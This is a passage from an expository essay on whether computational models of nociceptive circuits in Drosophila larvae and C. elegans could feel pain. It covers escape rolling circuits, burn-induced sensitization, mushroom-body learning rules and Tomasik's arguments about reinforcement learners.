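Silencing the neurons had the opposite effect. On a surface at 40 °C, ordinary larvae rolled a median of three times, and larvae with silenced neurons a median of zero. When these larvae did roll, each roll took an average of 1.54 seconds instead of 0.84, and their bodies were less sharply curved. Silencing did not change how soon the first roll began. Burgos and colleagues suggest that a deep bend helps the larva direct its muscle force sideways, though they did not test the mechanics.

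The most informative experiment activated the Down-and-Back neurons while silencing Goro. With Goro working, 61 per cent of larvae bent and then rolled, and the rest only bent. With Goro silenced, 12 per cent rolled and the rest only bent. Down-and-Back neurons therefore make the body bend without Goro. The wiring fits this result, because these neurons contact cells that drive the motor neurons and also reach Goro indirectly. The fly line used in these experiments also labels some other neurons, but activating only the labelled brain cells caused no rolling, and neither did activating two other labelled types of nerve-cord cell.

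Burgos and colleagues call the escape "modular" because its parts can occur separately. To reproduce this, a model would need separate signals for bending, rolling and crawling, and some way to make them happen in order. A single output for "escape" would not be enough, nor would a model in which Goro controlled everything.

### A brake from above

Down-and-Back neurons lie in the nerve cord, so bending without Goro is not an example of the brain controlling the cord. A clearer example is a pair of neurons called SeIN128, which Zhu, Boivin and colleagues (2024) studied in *Feedback inhibition by a descending GABAergic neuron regulates timing of escape behavior*. Their cell bodies lie in the subesophageal zone, where the brain meets the nerve cord. Their axons descend through the cord and release GABA, a neurotransmitter that usually inhibits other neurons.

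When Zhu and colleagues activated all the Basins with light for 30 seconds, larvae spent an average of 7.2 seconds rolling. When they activated SeIN128 as well, this fell to 1.8 seconds. The first roll ended sooner and crawling began earlier, but crawling was no faster. Activating SeIN128 without the Basins caused no crawling, turning or other extra movement during the stimulation. SeIN128 seems to inhibit rolling, and crawling starts when rolling stops.

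Basin-2 and A00c excite SeIN128, which inhibits both in return, forming a feedback loop. After the Basins became active, SeIN128's response took about three seconds to peak, while A00c responded without such a delay. The loop could therefore let a roll begin and then help end it.

Blocking the brake mostly gave the expected results. Interfering with the release of GABA from SeIN128 raised the proportion of larvae that rolled from 23.6 to 45.2 per cent and lengthened a typical bout from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds. Silencing the neurons with tetanus toxin made rolls last longer and delayed crawling. Because the toxin acts throughout development, the larva's nervous system might have adjusted to it, so the team also silenced SeIN128 temporarily by warming larvae that carried a heat-sensitive protein. This raised the proportion that rolled from 60.4 to 79.7 per cent and delayed the end of the first roll,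 but it did not significantly lengthen individual bouts or delay crawling. The evidence that the brake limits rolling is therefore stronger than the evidence that it sets when crawling begins.

Zhu and colleagues also made a prediction from the connectome that turned out to be wrong. Because SeIN128 forms synapses with Basin-2 but has no known synapses with Basin-4, they expected it to reduce the rolling that Basin-2 causes but have little effect on the rolling that Basin-4 causes. Activating SeIN128 lowered the proportion of larvae that rolled from 66.7 to 24.4 per cent with Basin-2, and from 66.7 to 26.8 per cent with Basin-4. They concluded that SeIN128 probably also acts downstream of Basin-4.

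The connectome already contained at least one indirect route by which SeIN128 could act as a brake, since Basin-4 excites A00c and SeIN128 inhibits it. The mistake was to look only at direct connections. A simulation of the whole circuit might have avoided it, which is a good reason to build one even if it would feel nothing.

SeIN128 is probably one of several controls. It receives input from the mushroom body, a brain region important for learning, which suggests that experience could affect rolling. Zhu and colleagues also cite studies in which insulin signalling and a neuropeptide related to a mammalian gut hormone reduce nociception through other descending neurons. A larva's response to injury therefore depends partly on the state of the animal outside the nerve cord, and a model of the nerve cord alone would have to represent these influences as fixed numbers.

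This control makes rolling more than a fixed reflex, but it is not by itself a sign of feeling, since a heater with a thermostat also switches itself off through feedback. SeIN128 ends the roll, but whatever would make an injury painful, if anything does, could already have stopped by then or could continue afterward.

### The model in the 2015 paper

Ohyama and colleagues included one mathematical model of the network, to explore why the larva combines vibration and nociception more than once on the way to Goro. The model is simple enough to calculate by hand. Its two inputs, vibration (V) and nociceptor activity (N), each run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units. Its three nodes are P, for neurons that receive only vibration, such as Basin-1; M, for neurons that receive both senses, such as Basin-4; and R, for rolling.

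Each node converts its total input, E, into an output with the same S-shaped curve:

f(E) = C / (1 + e^(−(E − θ)/10))

The threshold θ is the input at which the curve is steepest. Well below it the output is close to zero, and well above it the output levels off. The constant C makes the output exactly 100 when the input is 100. With one of the paper's example sets of thresholds and weights, the model is:

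- P = f(V), with θ = 40
- M = f(0.26 × V + 0.74 × N), with θ = 50
- R = f(0.31 × P + 0.69 × M), with θ = 75

Suppose the nociceptors are as active as possible and there is no vibration, so that N is 100 and V is 0. P is then only 1.8. The input to M is 74, which gives an output of 92.3. The input to R is 0.31 × 1.8 + 0.69 × 92.3, or about 64.2. This is below R's threshold of 75, so R is only 27.5. Working through other stimuli in the same way gives this table:

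| Vibration (V) | Nociceptors (N) | P | M | Rolling (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 88.3 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 60 | 1.8 | 36.6 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 60 | 88.3 | 73.6 | 62.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 1.8 | 92.3 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Two moderate stimuli that each produce almost no output alone produce an output of 62.6 together, which resembles the larva's behaviour. This happens because P and M can push R past its threshold only when they act together.

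The team built most of this resemblance into the model, so it is not an independent success. Instead of taking the weights from the connectome, they required the strongest vibration alone to produce an output near 0 and the strongest nociceptor activity alone to produce one near 30, as in their experiments. Among the weights that met both requirements, they chose those that gave the largest response when the two inputs were about equally strong.

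The model tests the value of combining the senses twice. The paper gives example weights for a version in which R ignores P, so the senses combine only in M. For two inputs of 60, that version gives about 50 instead of 62.6. Ohyama and colleagues found that the two-stage arrangement was more sensitive to weak combinations wherever both versions could meet the requirements. This supports one possible reason for evolution to favour such wiring, but it is not evidence that evolution did so for that reason.

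The model is a minimal simulation of an injured larva. Each node can stand for many neurons. The model leaves out Goro, bending, crawling and the brake, and it doesn't show how activity changes over time, because its equations give only the level at which activity would settle. R also represents the share of a group of larvae that roll, so an output of 62.6 cannot describe one larva, which either rolls or doesn't.

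The claim for this circuit model is the weakest of those in the first section, that it reproduces some behaviour. The model can run in three spreadsheet cells. A functionalist has no more reason to think it feels pain than to think the four-neuron worm does, and arguably less, since the worm example changes over time and this model does not.

### What a model from nociceptor to rolling would need

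Neither Burgos and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues simulated the network, so the three studies contain no model that runs from a nociceptor to a rolling body. Others may have built one. Modellers have simulated the larva's crawling and activity across the adult fly brain, but they could not simply reuse those models for rolling. A crawling larva sends waves of muscle contraction along its body, whereas a rolling larva turns about its long axis while bent. A model of the adult brain does not include the larva's Basin or Goro neurons.

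In the 2015 model, as in the four-neuron worm, the input is labeled harmful but damages nothing. To be at risk, a simulated larva would need a body whose condition could get worse and affect what the larva could do next.

A model that started with heat on the skin and ended with a rolling larva would need at least the following:

- Nociceptors that turn heat or pressure into firing. The experiments with added channels skip this step, so they can't supply the numbers for it. The firing threshold of about 38 °C is a start.
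- The wiring of the whole nerve cord. The 2015 images cover a larva's entire nervous system, but the team traced the Basins' partners from only one segment and could not assign 18.5 per cent of the receiving sites to an identifiable neuron.
- The sign, strength and speed of the connections. The images show fast chemical synapses, and a count of synapses is only a rough guide to strength. Down-and-Back neurons probably also release neuropeptides. The three-second delay in SeIN128 matters as much as the fact that it inhibits.
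- Motor neurons and muscles. In 2018, Burgos and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which muscles the larva uses to bend and roll, or how its segments coordinate. Zhu and colleagues cite later work suggesting that different neurons drive the muscles in rolling and in crawling.
- A body and a surface. The model has to get the C shape, the grip of the skin on the ground and the force of the muscles roughly right, or correct neural activity will produce the wrong movement. Movement should also change what the sensory neurons detect.
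- Variation between larvae, since even activating Goro makes only about three-quarters of them roll.

Another complication is that the connectome comes from a six-hour-old larva, while the behavioural experiments of 2015 used much older larvae, in the third and last larval stage. The wiring is, however, fairly consistent between individuals. When Ohyama and colleagues compared two young larvae, all 36 connections between neuron types that they could check on both sides of one animal were also present in the other.

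The experiments would also be good tests of such a model, if the modellers had not used the same results to tune it. Deleting the simulated Goro neurons should leave a larva that bends but rarely rolls. Deleting the Down-and-Back neurons should make rolls rarer and slower without delaying the first one. Activating SeIN128 should shorten rolling whether Basin-2 or Basin-4 triggered it.

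## How injury changes later behaviour through sensitization and learning

The worm and larva models described so far leave out sensitization and learning, which can change how a living animal responds for hours or days after an injury. In people, such changes go along with pain, as when a sunburned shoulder hurts under a shirt. A plastic circuit model, which includes these changes, therefore looks like a better candidate for pain than a model of a reflex, though how much better depends on what the changes consist of.

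### Sensitization after a burn

Babcock, Landry and Galko (2009) introduced the standard experiment in *Cytokine Signaling Mediates UV-Induced Nociceptive Sensitization in Drosophila Larvae*. An experimenter anesthetizes a larva with ether, lays it belly down on a microscope slide and exposes it to ultraviolet light, which damages the skin along the middle of its back. Hours later, the experimenter touches the larva with a heated probe and records whether and how soon it rolls away.

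Burned larvae show both hyperalgesia and allodynia. Hyperalgesia is an exaggerated response to a stimulus that was already noxious, as when a hot shower becomes unbearable on sunburned skin. Allodynia is a response to a stimulus that was harmless before, as when a shirt hurts sunburned skin. In medicine both words refer to pain, but in work on larvae, and here, they describe only how readily the animal withdraws.

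The stimulus an experimenter chooses determines which change the test detects. *Drosophila as a Model to Study the Mechanism of Nociception* describes using a 41 °C probe to test for allodynia and a 45 °C probe to test normal nociception. *The insulin receptor regulates the persistence of mechanical nociceptive sensitization* describes a similar test with pressure, using 200 kilopascals for allodynia and 462 for hyperalgesia, and counts a response only if the larva rolls completely within two seconds. The line between harmless and harmful stimuli is partly a convention. Boivin and colleagues note that a probe between 38 and 42 °C makes even uninjured larvae roll, though only after a long delay.

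Babcock and colleagues traced allodynia to Eiger, the fly's version of tumour necrosis factor, a protein that also carries inflammatory signals in mammals. In their account, dying skin cells release Eiger, which binds to a receptor called Wengen on the larva's nociceptors. *Drosophila caspase activity is required independently of apoptosis to produce active TNF/Eiger* (Jo, Im and colleagues, 2017) later confirmed Eiger's role but found that the cells don't have to die. The team studied Dronc, an enzyme that makes a damaged cell kill itself by switching on other enzymes that destroy it. When they disabled those other enzymes, the skin cells survived the ultraviolet light, but the larvae still developed allodynia. When they disabled Dronc, the cells also survived, but the larvae did not develop allodynia.

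Jo and colleagues also found substantial allodynia without dying cells after a weak dose of ultraviolet light, 8 millijoules per square centimetre. At 20 millijoules per square centimetre, the highest dose that all larvae survive, about 70 per cent of larvae responded to the normally harmless probe. Dying cells appeared both in larvae that responded and in larvae that did not.

Dronc probably helps skin cells to make or release a shorter, soluble form of Eiger. When the team made skin cells produce this form, larvae that had never been under the lamp developed allodynia, although no cells died. Soluble Eiger made in fat or blood cells had no such effect, so the protein may have to reach the nociceptors from the skin around them. There it sets off a chain of signals that ends in the cell's nucleus and changes which genes are active. In nociceptors engineered to make extra Eiger, 49 genes were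 at least twice as active as normal. Interfering with one of them, *E(z)*, reduced allodynia.

Two other signals act on the same nociceptors. One is tachykinin, a relative of the mammalian neuropeptide substance P, which larvae produce after the burn, according to Boivin and colleagues. It removes the inhibition on an ion channel called TrpA1 and sensitizes the channel, so the nociceptors respond more to heat and the larva is more likely to roll. This route does not depend on Dronc, because Jo and colleagues reduced Dronc without blocking the sensitization that tachykinin signalling causes.

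The other signal is insulin, which helps end sensitization after an injury. Im, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Drosophila Insulin receptor regulates the persistence of injury-induced nociceptive sensitization*, tested larvae with a 43 °C probe before and after a burn. In ordinary larvae, hyperalgesia peaked about 8 hours after the burn and had gone by 24 hours. Larvae with a defective insulin receptor responded about as often as ordinary ones before the burn and 8 hours after it, but were still hypersensitive at 24 hours. So were larvae whose insulin-producing cells the team had silenced, and larvae raised on a high-sugar diet, which imitates type 2 diabetes. In their review, Boivin and colleagues write in one place that insulin released on injury induces sensitization, and in another that losing insulin signalling makes larvae roll more long after the injury. The experiments support the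 second statement.

Removing the insulin receptor from the sensory neurons, but not from muscle, fat or blood cells, prolonged the hyperalgesia, and the effect grew worse through the rest of the larval stage. Eight hours after the burn, larvae with an insulin receptor that was always active responded less than uninjured larvae. Insulin signalling in the nociceptors therefore helps to end sensitization.

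All these changes take place in the skin and sensory neurons, before any signal reaches the nerve cord. Simulating Eiger, tachykinin and insulin signalling in detail would make a program a better model of an injured larva, but the cases of people with spinal cord injuries suggest that the added detail would be in the part of the pathway that matters least for feeling.

### Changes in the nerve cord and in the worm

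Long exposure to noxious stimuli can also weaken a larva's responses. Larvae raised in food that contains noxious chemicals roll less when experimenters activate their nociceptors, and activating the nociceptors with light throughout development has the same effect. *Serotonergic Modulation Enables Pathway-Specific Plasticity in a Developing Sensory Circuit in Drosophila* (Kaneko, Macara and colleagues, 2017) traces this effect to a feedback circuit. The nociceptors excite interneurons in the nerve cord, including the Basins. These interneurons excite neurons that release serotonin, which reduces transmission from the nociceptors to the interneurons. Early noxious input makes the nociceptors' endings more sensitive to this feedback.

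The vibration-sensing neurons contact the same interneurons, yet their signals were unaffected. To reproduce this, a model would need an adjustable strength for each connection from a nociceptor, and a rule that changes only those strengths. Making the simulated Basins less excitable would weaken the response to vibration too. Early experience can also increase sensitivity. Boivin and colleagues cite work in which larvae raised in the cold became more responsive to low temperatures, through different sensory neurons.

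Because the signal is weaker from the first synapse onward, the Basins pass less of it to the brain and to Goro, the command neurons for rolling. If larvae feel pain, and that pain depends on what reaches the brain, a larva raised in irritating food should feel less pain.

In the worm, sensitization can spread from one sense to another. Chew and colleagues (2018), in *An Afferent Neuropeptide System Transmits Mechanosensory Signals Triggering Sensitization and Arousal*, found that an unpleasantly strong mechanical stimulus makes a worm move more and respond more readily to harmful chemicals. The touch neurons release neuropeptides called FLP-20, which act through the receptor FRPR-3 in a single cell, RID, that specializes in releasing neuropeptides of its own.

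The connectome does not show this signal, so someone modelling the worm from its wiring alone would have no reason to let a tap on the body change the response to detergent. Pechuk and colleagues' model of the nociceptive circuit contains neither the touch neurons nor RID, so it can't reproduce this effect with any of its 667 successful sets of values. The worm's change is also broader than the larva's allodynia, because one event alters both how much the worm moves and how it responds to a different kind of threat.

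### A threshold that moves

A model needs very little to sensitize. Suppose a simulated larva responds to heat above a threshold T, which is normally 42 °C. A burn lowers T to 38 °C. Every eight hours after that, T moves halfway back to normal:

new T = T + 0.5 × (42 − T)

The strength of the response is the probe's temperature minus T, or zero if the probe is cooler than T. All these numbers are illustrative. The table shows how the simulated larva responds to the touch of a mild probe at 40.5 °C and a hot one at 45 °C.

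| Time | Threshold T (°C) | Response to 40.5 °C | Response to 45 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the burn | 42 | 0 | 3 |
| Just after | 38 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 8 hours | 40 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 16 hours | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 24 hours | 41.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

The new response to the mild probe is allodynia, and the stronger response to the hot probe is hyperalgesia. In the model, the change in T produces both. The model can also imitate a larva without working insulin receptors if T takes 24 hours instead of eight to return halfway to its original value. T is then 40 °C after a day, and the mild probe still causes a response.

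The toy model also fails to match real larvae in three ways. Its sensitivity peaks immediately after injury, whereas in burned larvae the soluble form of Eiger peaks 8 to 16 hours later, so a realistic model needs at least one more variable that builds up slowly. It cannot reproduce the larvae with the always-active insulin receptor, because a threshold that only returns to 42 °C never makes an injured animal less sensitive than a healthy one. Hyperalgesia and allodynia also follow different time courses in real larvae. By 24 hours the response to a 43 °C probe is back to normal, but that is when experimenters typically test for allodynia at 41 °C. A single threshold low enough to explain the response at 41 °C would also strengthen the response at 43 °C, so at least two quantities must change, each with its own timing.

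Adding sensitization and learning to a simulation would take only a few more lines of code, and it would be hard to say that those lines brought the program closer to feeling anything. A smoke alarm could also be programmed to go off more easily for a day after a fire.

Engineers have built the rule into hardware. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *An artificial nociceptor based on a diffusive memristor*, used a single electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has recently received. They report that it reproduces sensitization and "no adaptation" (the response does not fade while a harmful stimulus continues), two features that distinguish nociceptors from other sensory receptors. They then built the component into an alarm system.

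A 2026 review, *Self‐Powered Neuromorphic Touch Sensors Based on Triboelectric Devices*, says that an artificial nociceptor should respond only above a threshold, keep responding while the harmful stimulus lasts, return to its baseline sensitivity afterwards, and sensitize after an injury, showing both allodynia and hyperalgesia. In memristors used as artificial nociceptors, the threshold is the voltage at which the device starts conducting, and the return to baseline comes from the gradual decay of its output.

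Later studies tested for the same features in devices made of other materials. *A Bioinspired Artificial Injury Response System Based on a Robust Polymer Memristor* reports a device that gave different currents for pulses of one to five volts. To measure recovery, the experimenters sent a strong pulse, waited between a tenth of a millisecond and three seconds, and sent a weaker one. *Unveiling the switching mechanism of robust tetrazine-based memristive nociceptors* describes a component that passes current only when the input exceeds its threshold. In these papers, "injury" means a strong voltage pulse, and the output is sometimes called a pain signal.

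Calling these electronic components nociceptors is like calling a camera's sensor a retina. They reproduce how a nociceptor transforms its input, but over seconds instead of hours. If sensitization were enough for pain, a tiny component on a circuit board would be in pain, and almost nobody believes that. Anyone who treats sensitization as evidence of pain therefore has to say that it counts only alongside other features, such as a nervous system that the sensitized signal can influence.

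### Learning what to avoid

Sensitization makes an animal more careful in general, while learning lets it avoid a particular thing, such as a smell that came before a burn or an electric shock. In flies this learning happens mainly in the mushroom body, which has fewer than two hundred neurons in the larva (Jürgensen, Khalili and Nawrot, 2019, *Reinforcement-mediated plasticity in a spiking model of the drosophila larva olfactory system*).

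A smell activates a small subset of the mushroom body's main cells, the Kenyon cells. These contact output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. A punishment such as a shock activates dopamine neurons, and the dopamine they release changes the strength of the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons. In models of this process, punishment weakens the connections to the output neurons that promote approach. When the smell returns, it drives approach less strongly, so avoidance outweighs approach and the animal turns away.

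Many of the output neurons also send signals back to the dopamine neurons. Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, propose that this feedback tells the dopamine neurons how much punishment the animal already expects. The dopamine neurons would then signal the difference between the punishment that came and the punishment expected, which modellers call the prediction error. A simple version of the rule is

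new V = V + a × (L − V)

Here V is the value the animal has learned for the smell, L is the value of what happened, and a is the learning rate, which is between 0 and 1. In this example, a is 0.5 and a shock has the value −8. The animal has not yet learned anything about the smell, so V starts at 0.

| Trial | V before | Shock L | Error L − V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −8 | −8 | −4 |
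| 2 | −4 | −8 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | −6 | −8 | −2 | −7 |

The animal learns less from each successive shock because it already expects more of each one. If the smell comes a fourth time without a shock, L is 0, the error is +7, and V rises to −3.5. The moving threshold in the earlier example followed the same rule, with 42 °C in place of L.

The rule also predicts blocking, in which a smell already associated with shock reduces learning about a new one. After the three trials, the animal might meet the old smell together with a new one and then receive a shock. If it adds up its expectations, it expects −7 and gets −8. The error is only −1, so the new smell acquires a value of −0.5 instead of the −4 it would have reached on its own. Bennett and colleagues found that their simulations reproduced a broad range of conditioning and blocking experiments. They also showed that an animal may be learning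 from prediction errors even when an experiment finds no blocking.

Whether flies use this rule is uncertain. In *Predictive olfactory learning in Drosophila*, Zhao, Widmer and colleagues (2021) reported behavioural results that a simple pairing of smell and shock could not explain well, and proposed two models that could. In one, dopamine neurons signal the error, so in the table their signal would shrink from 8 to 4 to 2. In the other, they signal the target, which is the full strength of the shock, so their signal would be 8 each time and the comparison with the expected value would happen elsewhere.

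One set of recordings goes against the idea that dopamine neurons in flies signal prediction error. *Trace Conditioning in Drosophila Induces Associative Plasticity in Mushroom Body Kenyon Cells* reports that these neurons responded to a punishment just as strongly in flies that had learned to expect it after a smell as in flies that had received the two unpaired. Leaving the punishment out after training did not change their activity either, whereas dopamine neurons in mammals do respond to such an omission. The fly neurons did respond more to the smell after training. The recordings covered one genetically labelled population, so other dopamine neurons might behave differently. Webb (2024) reviews 25 years of models of learning in the mushroom body in *Beyond prediction error* and concludes that the learning rule, or rules, remain an open question. She suspects that modellers have missed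 what else the mushroom body can do because they assume it exists to reduce prediction error.

A simulation could therefore learn at the right speed through the wrong mechanism, which is the same problem the 667 worm circuits raised.

### Simulated learners

Jürgensen and colleagues built their model from the connectome of the larva's mushroom body, using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Input raises such a neuron's voltage, which leaks away over time, and the neuron fires a spike when the voltage reaches a threshold. In the model, each smell activates only a few Kenyon cells, and only briefly, because neurons inhibit one another and each neuron fires less readily when it keeps firing. Learning changes only the connections from the Kenyon cells to the output neurons, and Jürgensen and colleagues report that this is enough to account for fundamental features of the larva's learning.

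*A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* describes a simulated adult fly in which output neurons excite dopamine neurons. Training weakens the output neurons' response to a smell, so the smell excites the dopamine neurons less and learning slows. The simulated fly's performance levels off over repeated trials, much as in the table, although no neuron is assigned to compute L − V. If real flies work this way, the prediction error describes what the circuit achieves, and no single cell calculates it.

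These models of smell and learning send the punishment signal directly to the dopamine neurons, without simulating the burned skin, nociceptors or Basin neurons upstream. The sensitization experiments involve no smells. A plastic circuit model of an injured larva would have to combine sensitization with smell learning, so that the same simulated burn lowered the threshold for rolling and taught the animal which smell to avoid.

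The best-known simulation of a learned aversion in the worm does not learn. Some bacteria that make worms ill attract them at first. In *Dissection of a sensorimotor circuit underlying pathogen aversion in C. elegans*, Filipowicz, Lalsiamthara and Aballay (2022) kept worms for 24 hours on one such bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, or for four hours on another, *Enterococcus faecalis*. Afterwards the worms backed away from a drop of the same bacterium, but untrained worms did not. Worms trained on one species ignored the other, unless its smell had been in the dish during training. This suggests that the worms had learned to associate a smell with infection.

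The team then used the *C. elegans* Neural Interactome, a program that simulates the worm's whole nervous system from its connectome, to find out how a signal from the smell could reach the muscles. They knew that AWB, a pair of smell neurons, was necessary. When they injected current into the simulated AWB alone, the motor neurons for backward movement barely reacted, and one reached only 0.014 millivolts. When they also injected current into the command interneurons for reversing, the same neuron reached 39.2 millivolts, and the motor neurons oscillated with a period of about 2.5 seconds, as expected in a worm moving backward.

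AWB has no direct connection to the command interneurons, so other cells had to link them. Two pairs, AUA and RMG, were very active in the simulation. Deleting either pair stopped the oscillation, while deleting three other candidate types of neuron did not. Filipowicz and colleagues then killed AUA or RMG in living worms. Untrained worms behaved as before, but trained worms backed away from the bacteria less often and stayed longer on a patch they should have left. Nobody had linked either pair to this behaviour before, so the simulation led to a new discovery.

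Only the living worms learned, however. Each simulation covered a little over 12 seconds, whereas the training took hours. The team looked for a quick reflex partly because it fitted the time the program could simulate. Nothing in the simulation differs between trained and untrained worms, so the same wiring and injected current produce the same oscillation, although only trained worms respond to the bacteria. The experimenters switched on both AWB and the command interneurons by hand, a step that in the living worm depends on a change in its nervous system. Filipowicz and colleagues say it is still unclear how that change happens, and that the real activity may be quite different from the simulated activity even though the predictions about which neurons matter were right.

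### Is a punishment signal unpleasant?

Learning from punishment does not show that a simulated larva dislikes the punishment. The larva receives a negative number and changes so that it receives fewer negative numbers, but the minus sign is only a convention, as it was in the four-neuron worm.

Suppose we change the zero point, as economists do, by adding 10 to every value in the table. A shock is now worth 2 instead of −8, the absence of a shock is worth 10 instead of 0, and the smell starts at 10. Over the three trials the smell's value falls to 6, then 4, then 3. The errors are still −8, −4 and −2, and the smell still ends up 7 points below a harmless one. The simulated larva behaves exactly as before, but every value is now positive. It would be very strange if the first program suffered and the second felt pleasure.

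This argument comes from Tomasik's *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), an essay on programs that adjust their actions to increase their total numerical reward. He credits part of it to the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who pointed out that a robot whose rewards had all become positive would still yell for help when injured, so its pain could hardly have gone away. Tomasik notes that the zero point does matter if a program can end its own run, since negative rewards give it a reason to stop early and positive rewards a reason to continue. But he doubts that this could be the whole difference between pleasure and pain, because people who knew exactly when they would die could still tell the two apart.

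Tomasik considers other ways to distinguish pain from pleasure. A bad state could be one that the agent tries to leave and to avoid in future. Injury has to be bad in this sense, since an animal that found recovery rewarding would hurt itself in order to recover again. Yet a program that balances a pole could equally be described as seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one. He also suggests that pain may feel different from pleasure because of the processes that accompany it, as fear feels different from embarrassment. He mentions evidence that the human brain has partly separate systems for seeking and avoiding.

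That last point applies to flies, which makes them a harder case than the pole-balancer. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate. In models of the fly, reward and punishment act through different groups of dopamine neurons, which affect different output neurons. Adding 10 to every reward and punishment in such an animal would activate the wrong cells. A simulation that copied this arrangement would distinguish good from bad in its structure, and not only in how its programmer labelled the numbers. A functionalist could reasonably see this as the beginning of valence. An opponent could answer that the structure only separates what the animal approaches from what it avoids, much as a magnet attracts some things and repels others.

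Tomasik thinks that simple reinforcement learners matter morally, though only very slightly. He argues that sentience comes in degrees and depends on how many relevant operations a mind performs and how complex they are. He thinks reinforcement-learning programs perform simplified versions of some of these operations, since bursts of dopamine in mammals closely resemble the programs' error term. He also argues that these operations concern an agent's welfare, unlike addition or remembering the capital of France, because they give the agent goals and measure how well it is meeting them. He guesses that a fruit fly might matter thousands of times more than such a program for each step of learning, but says he made the number up.

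The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Tomasik argues that if sentience switched on all at once, then at some point in evolution two unconscious parents had a child who would grow up to be fully conscious, which he finds implausible. But sentience could come in degrees and still be absent from many things, just as a lamp with a dimmer brightens gradually but can also be off. Two unconscious parents might have had a child with the faintest trace of experience, while thermostats, memristors and three-line learning programs had none.

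His fallback for people who reject degrees is that they should still give some probability to the idea that these programs have experiences that matter. That is difficult to object to, but it does not help much in deciding about a simulated larva, because the same caution applies to nearly any program and the probability could be extremely small.

Tomasik also distinguishes learning from liking, which is useful even to readers who reject his conclusion. In people, he notes, dopamine comes to signal the cue that predicts a reward, while most of the pleasure still comes from the reward itself. The same seems likely for harm. By the third trial in the table, the error has shrunk to −2, but the shock is as strong as before, and there is no reason to think it hurts only a quarter as much as it did at first. If anything in the model corresponds to the unpleasantness of the shock, it is L, not the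 teaching signal, but L is only a number that the experimenter supplies. The learning rule therefore shows how an animal could use the badness of an injury, but not how an injury comes to be bad. Key and colleagues doubt that insects feel pain, so they would expect nothing in the mushroom body to explain this.

### Open-ended learning

Some researchers think a richer kind of learning would be better evidence. In their 2019 book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose unlimited associative learning as a marker of the point in evolution at which animals became conscious. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features, not only stimuli it already responds to. It can also connect events separated by a gap in time, use what it has learned as a basis for further learning, and revise the value it gives something when circumstances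 change. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that this kind of learning requires much the same abilities as a minimal form of experience, including binding features together, holding them for a while and evaluating them.

The larva meets part of this description. *High-throughput automated methods for classical and operant conditioning of Drosophila larvae* reports the first demonstration of trace conditioning in larvae, in which the animal learns to associate two stimuli that do not overlap in time. Larvae can also learn from their own actions. When experimenters used light to activate reward-signalling serotonin neurons each time a larva bent to one side, the larva came to prefer bending that way. According to the same paper, researchers have yet to demonstrate many other forms of associative learning in larvae.

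The rule V + a(L − V) would fail most of the test. It has no memory of a smell that has already gone when the shock arrives, and one smell can't teach the animal about another. Small additions repair both faults. A variable that decays slowly after each smell can bridge the gap. For learning that builds on earlier learning, programmers use a longer error term, which Tomasik gives as

error = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

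Here r is the reward or punishment at this step, V(next) is the learned value of what comes next, and γ is the discount applied to that future value. Suppose the old smell has a value of −7 and a new smell comes just before it, with no shock. If γ is 1, the error is 0 − 7 − 0, or −7. If a is 0.5, the new smell acquires a value of −3.5, so the program now avoids it even though no shock ever directly followed it.

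Programmers could keep making such additions until a program passed every item on the list, whereas the living larva has so far passed only some. Tomasik points out more generally that once people settle on a simple measure of sentience, someone can build a trivial system that scores well on it. He suggests using many measures at once and giving more credit to programs whose methods resemble those of brains.

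Ginsburg and Jablonka's proposal is about living animals, and it relies on the claim that evolution could not easily have produced this kind of learning without the other abilities that go with experience. A programmer can add each item in the test separately, in a few lines of code, without any of those abilities, so a program written to pass the test would give much weaker evidence of experience than an animal that passed it. Evidence from a simulation copied from a connectome would fall somewhere between the two. If a simulated larva built only from measured wiring and cell properties learned to avoid a smell without being programmed to, the ability would have come from the same organization that produces it in the larva. If the inference from learning to experience is sound for the animal, it would then be much harder to dismiss for the copy.

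## Lasting aversive states and trade-offs between harm and reward

Sensitization and learning each change something specific, such as how warm a probe must be before a larva rolls or which smell it avoids, whereas pain in people changes many things together. Someone with a badly burned hand may eat less, sleep poorly and struggle to concentrate long after the injury. To find out whether worms or flies have anything similar, biologists look for a valenced central state, a lasting positive or negative condition of the whole nervous system that changes many behaviours at once. The alternative is a chain of reflexes, in which each response triggers the next without a shared underlying state.

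### Four marks of a central state

Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, proposed four marks for recognizing such states in any animal. They call the states emotions, by which they mean states of the central nervous system that a stimulus triggers and that cause behaviour, changes in the body and, in people, feelings. They treat feelings as one effect of the state and not as part of it, so an animal could have the state and feel nothing.

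- The state scales. A stronger threat produces a stronger state and sometimes a different behaviour, as when a prey animal freezes while a predator is far away and runs when it comes close.
- The state has a sign, or valence. States come in opposites that produce opposite behaviours, such as approach and withdrawal.
- The state persists after its cause has gone. A person's heart rate and stress hormones can stay high for many minutes after a threat.
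- The state generalizes. Different stimuli can bring it about, and it changes how the animal responds to other things. Honeybees that experimenters had shaken hard became more pessimistic about an ambiguous smell.

In this list, valence means only that states push behaviour in opposite directions, which does not establish whether a state is unpleasant for the animal.

Scale and sign do little to rule out reflexes, since a withdrawal reflex can be stronger after a hotter touch and always moves the limb away. Persistence and generalization are stricter tests. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* describes generalization as "fan-in" and "fan-out", because many stimuli lead to one state and that state leads to many responses. The extent of fan-in and fan-out varies clearly between species.

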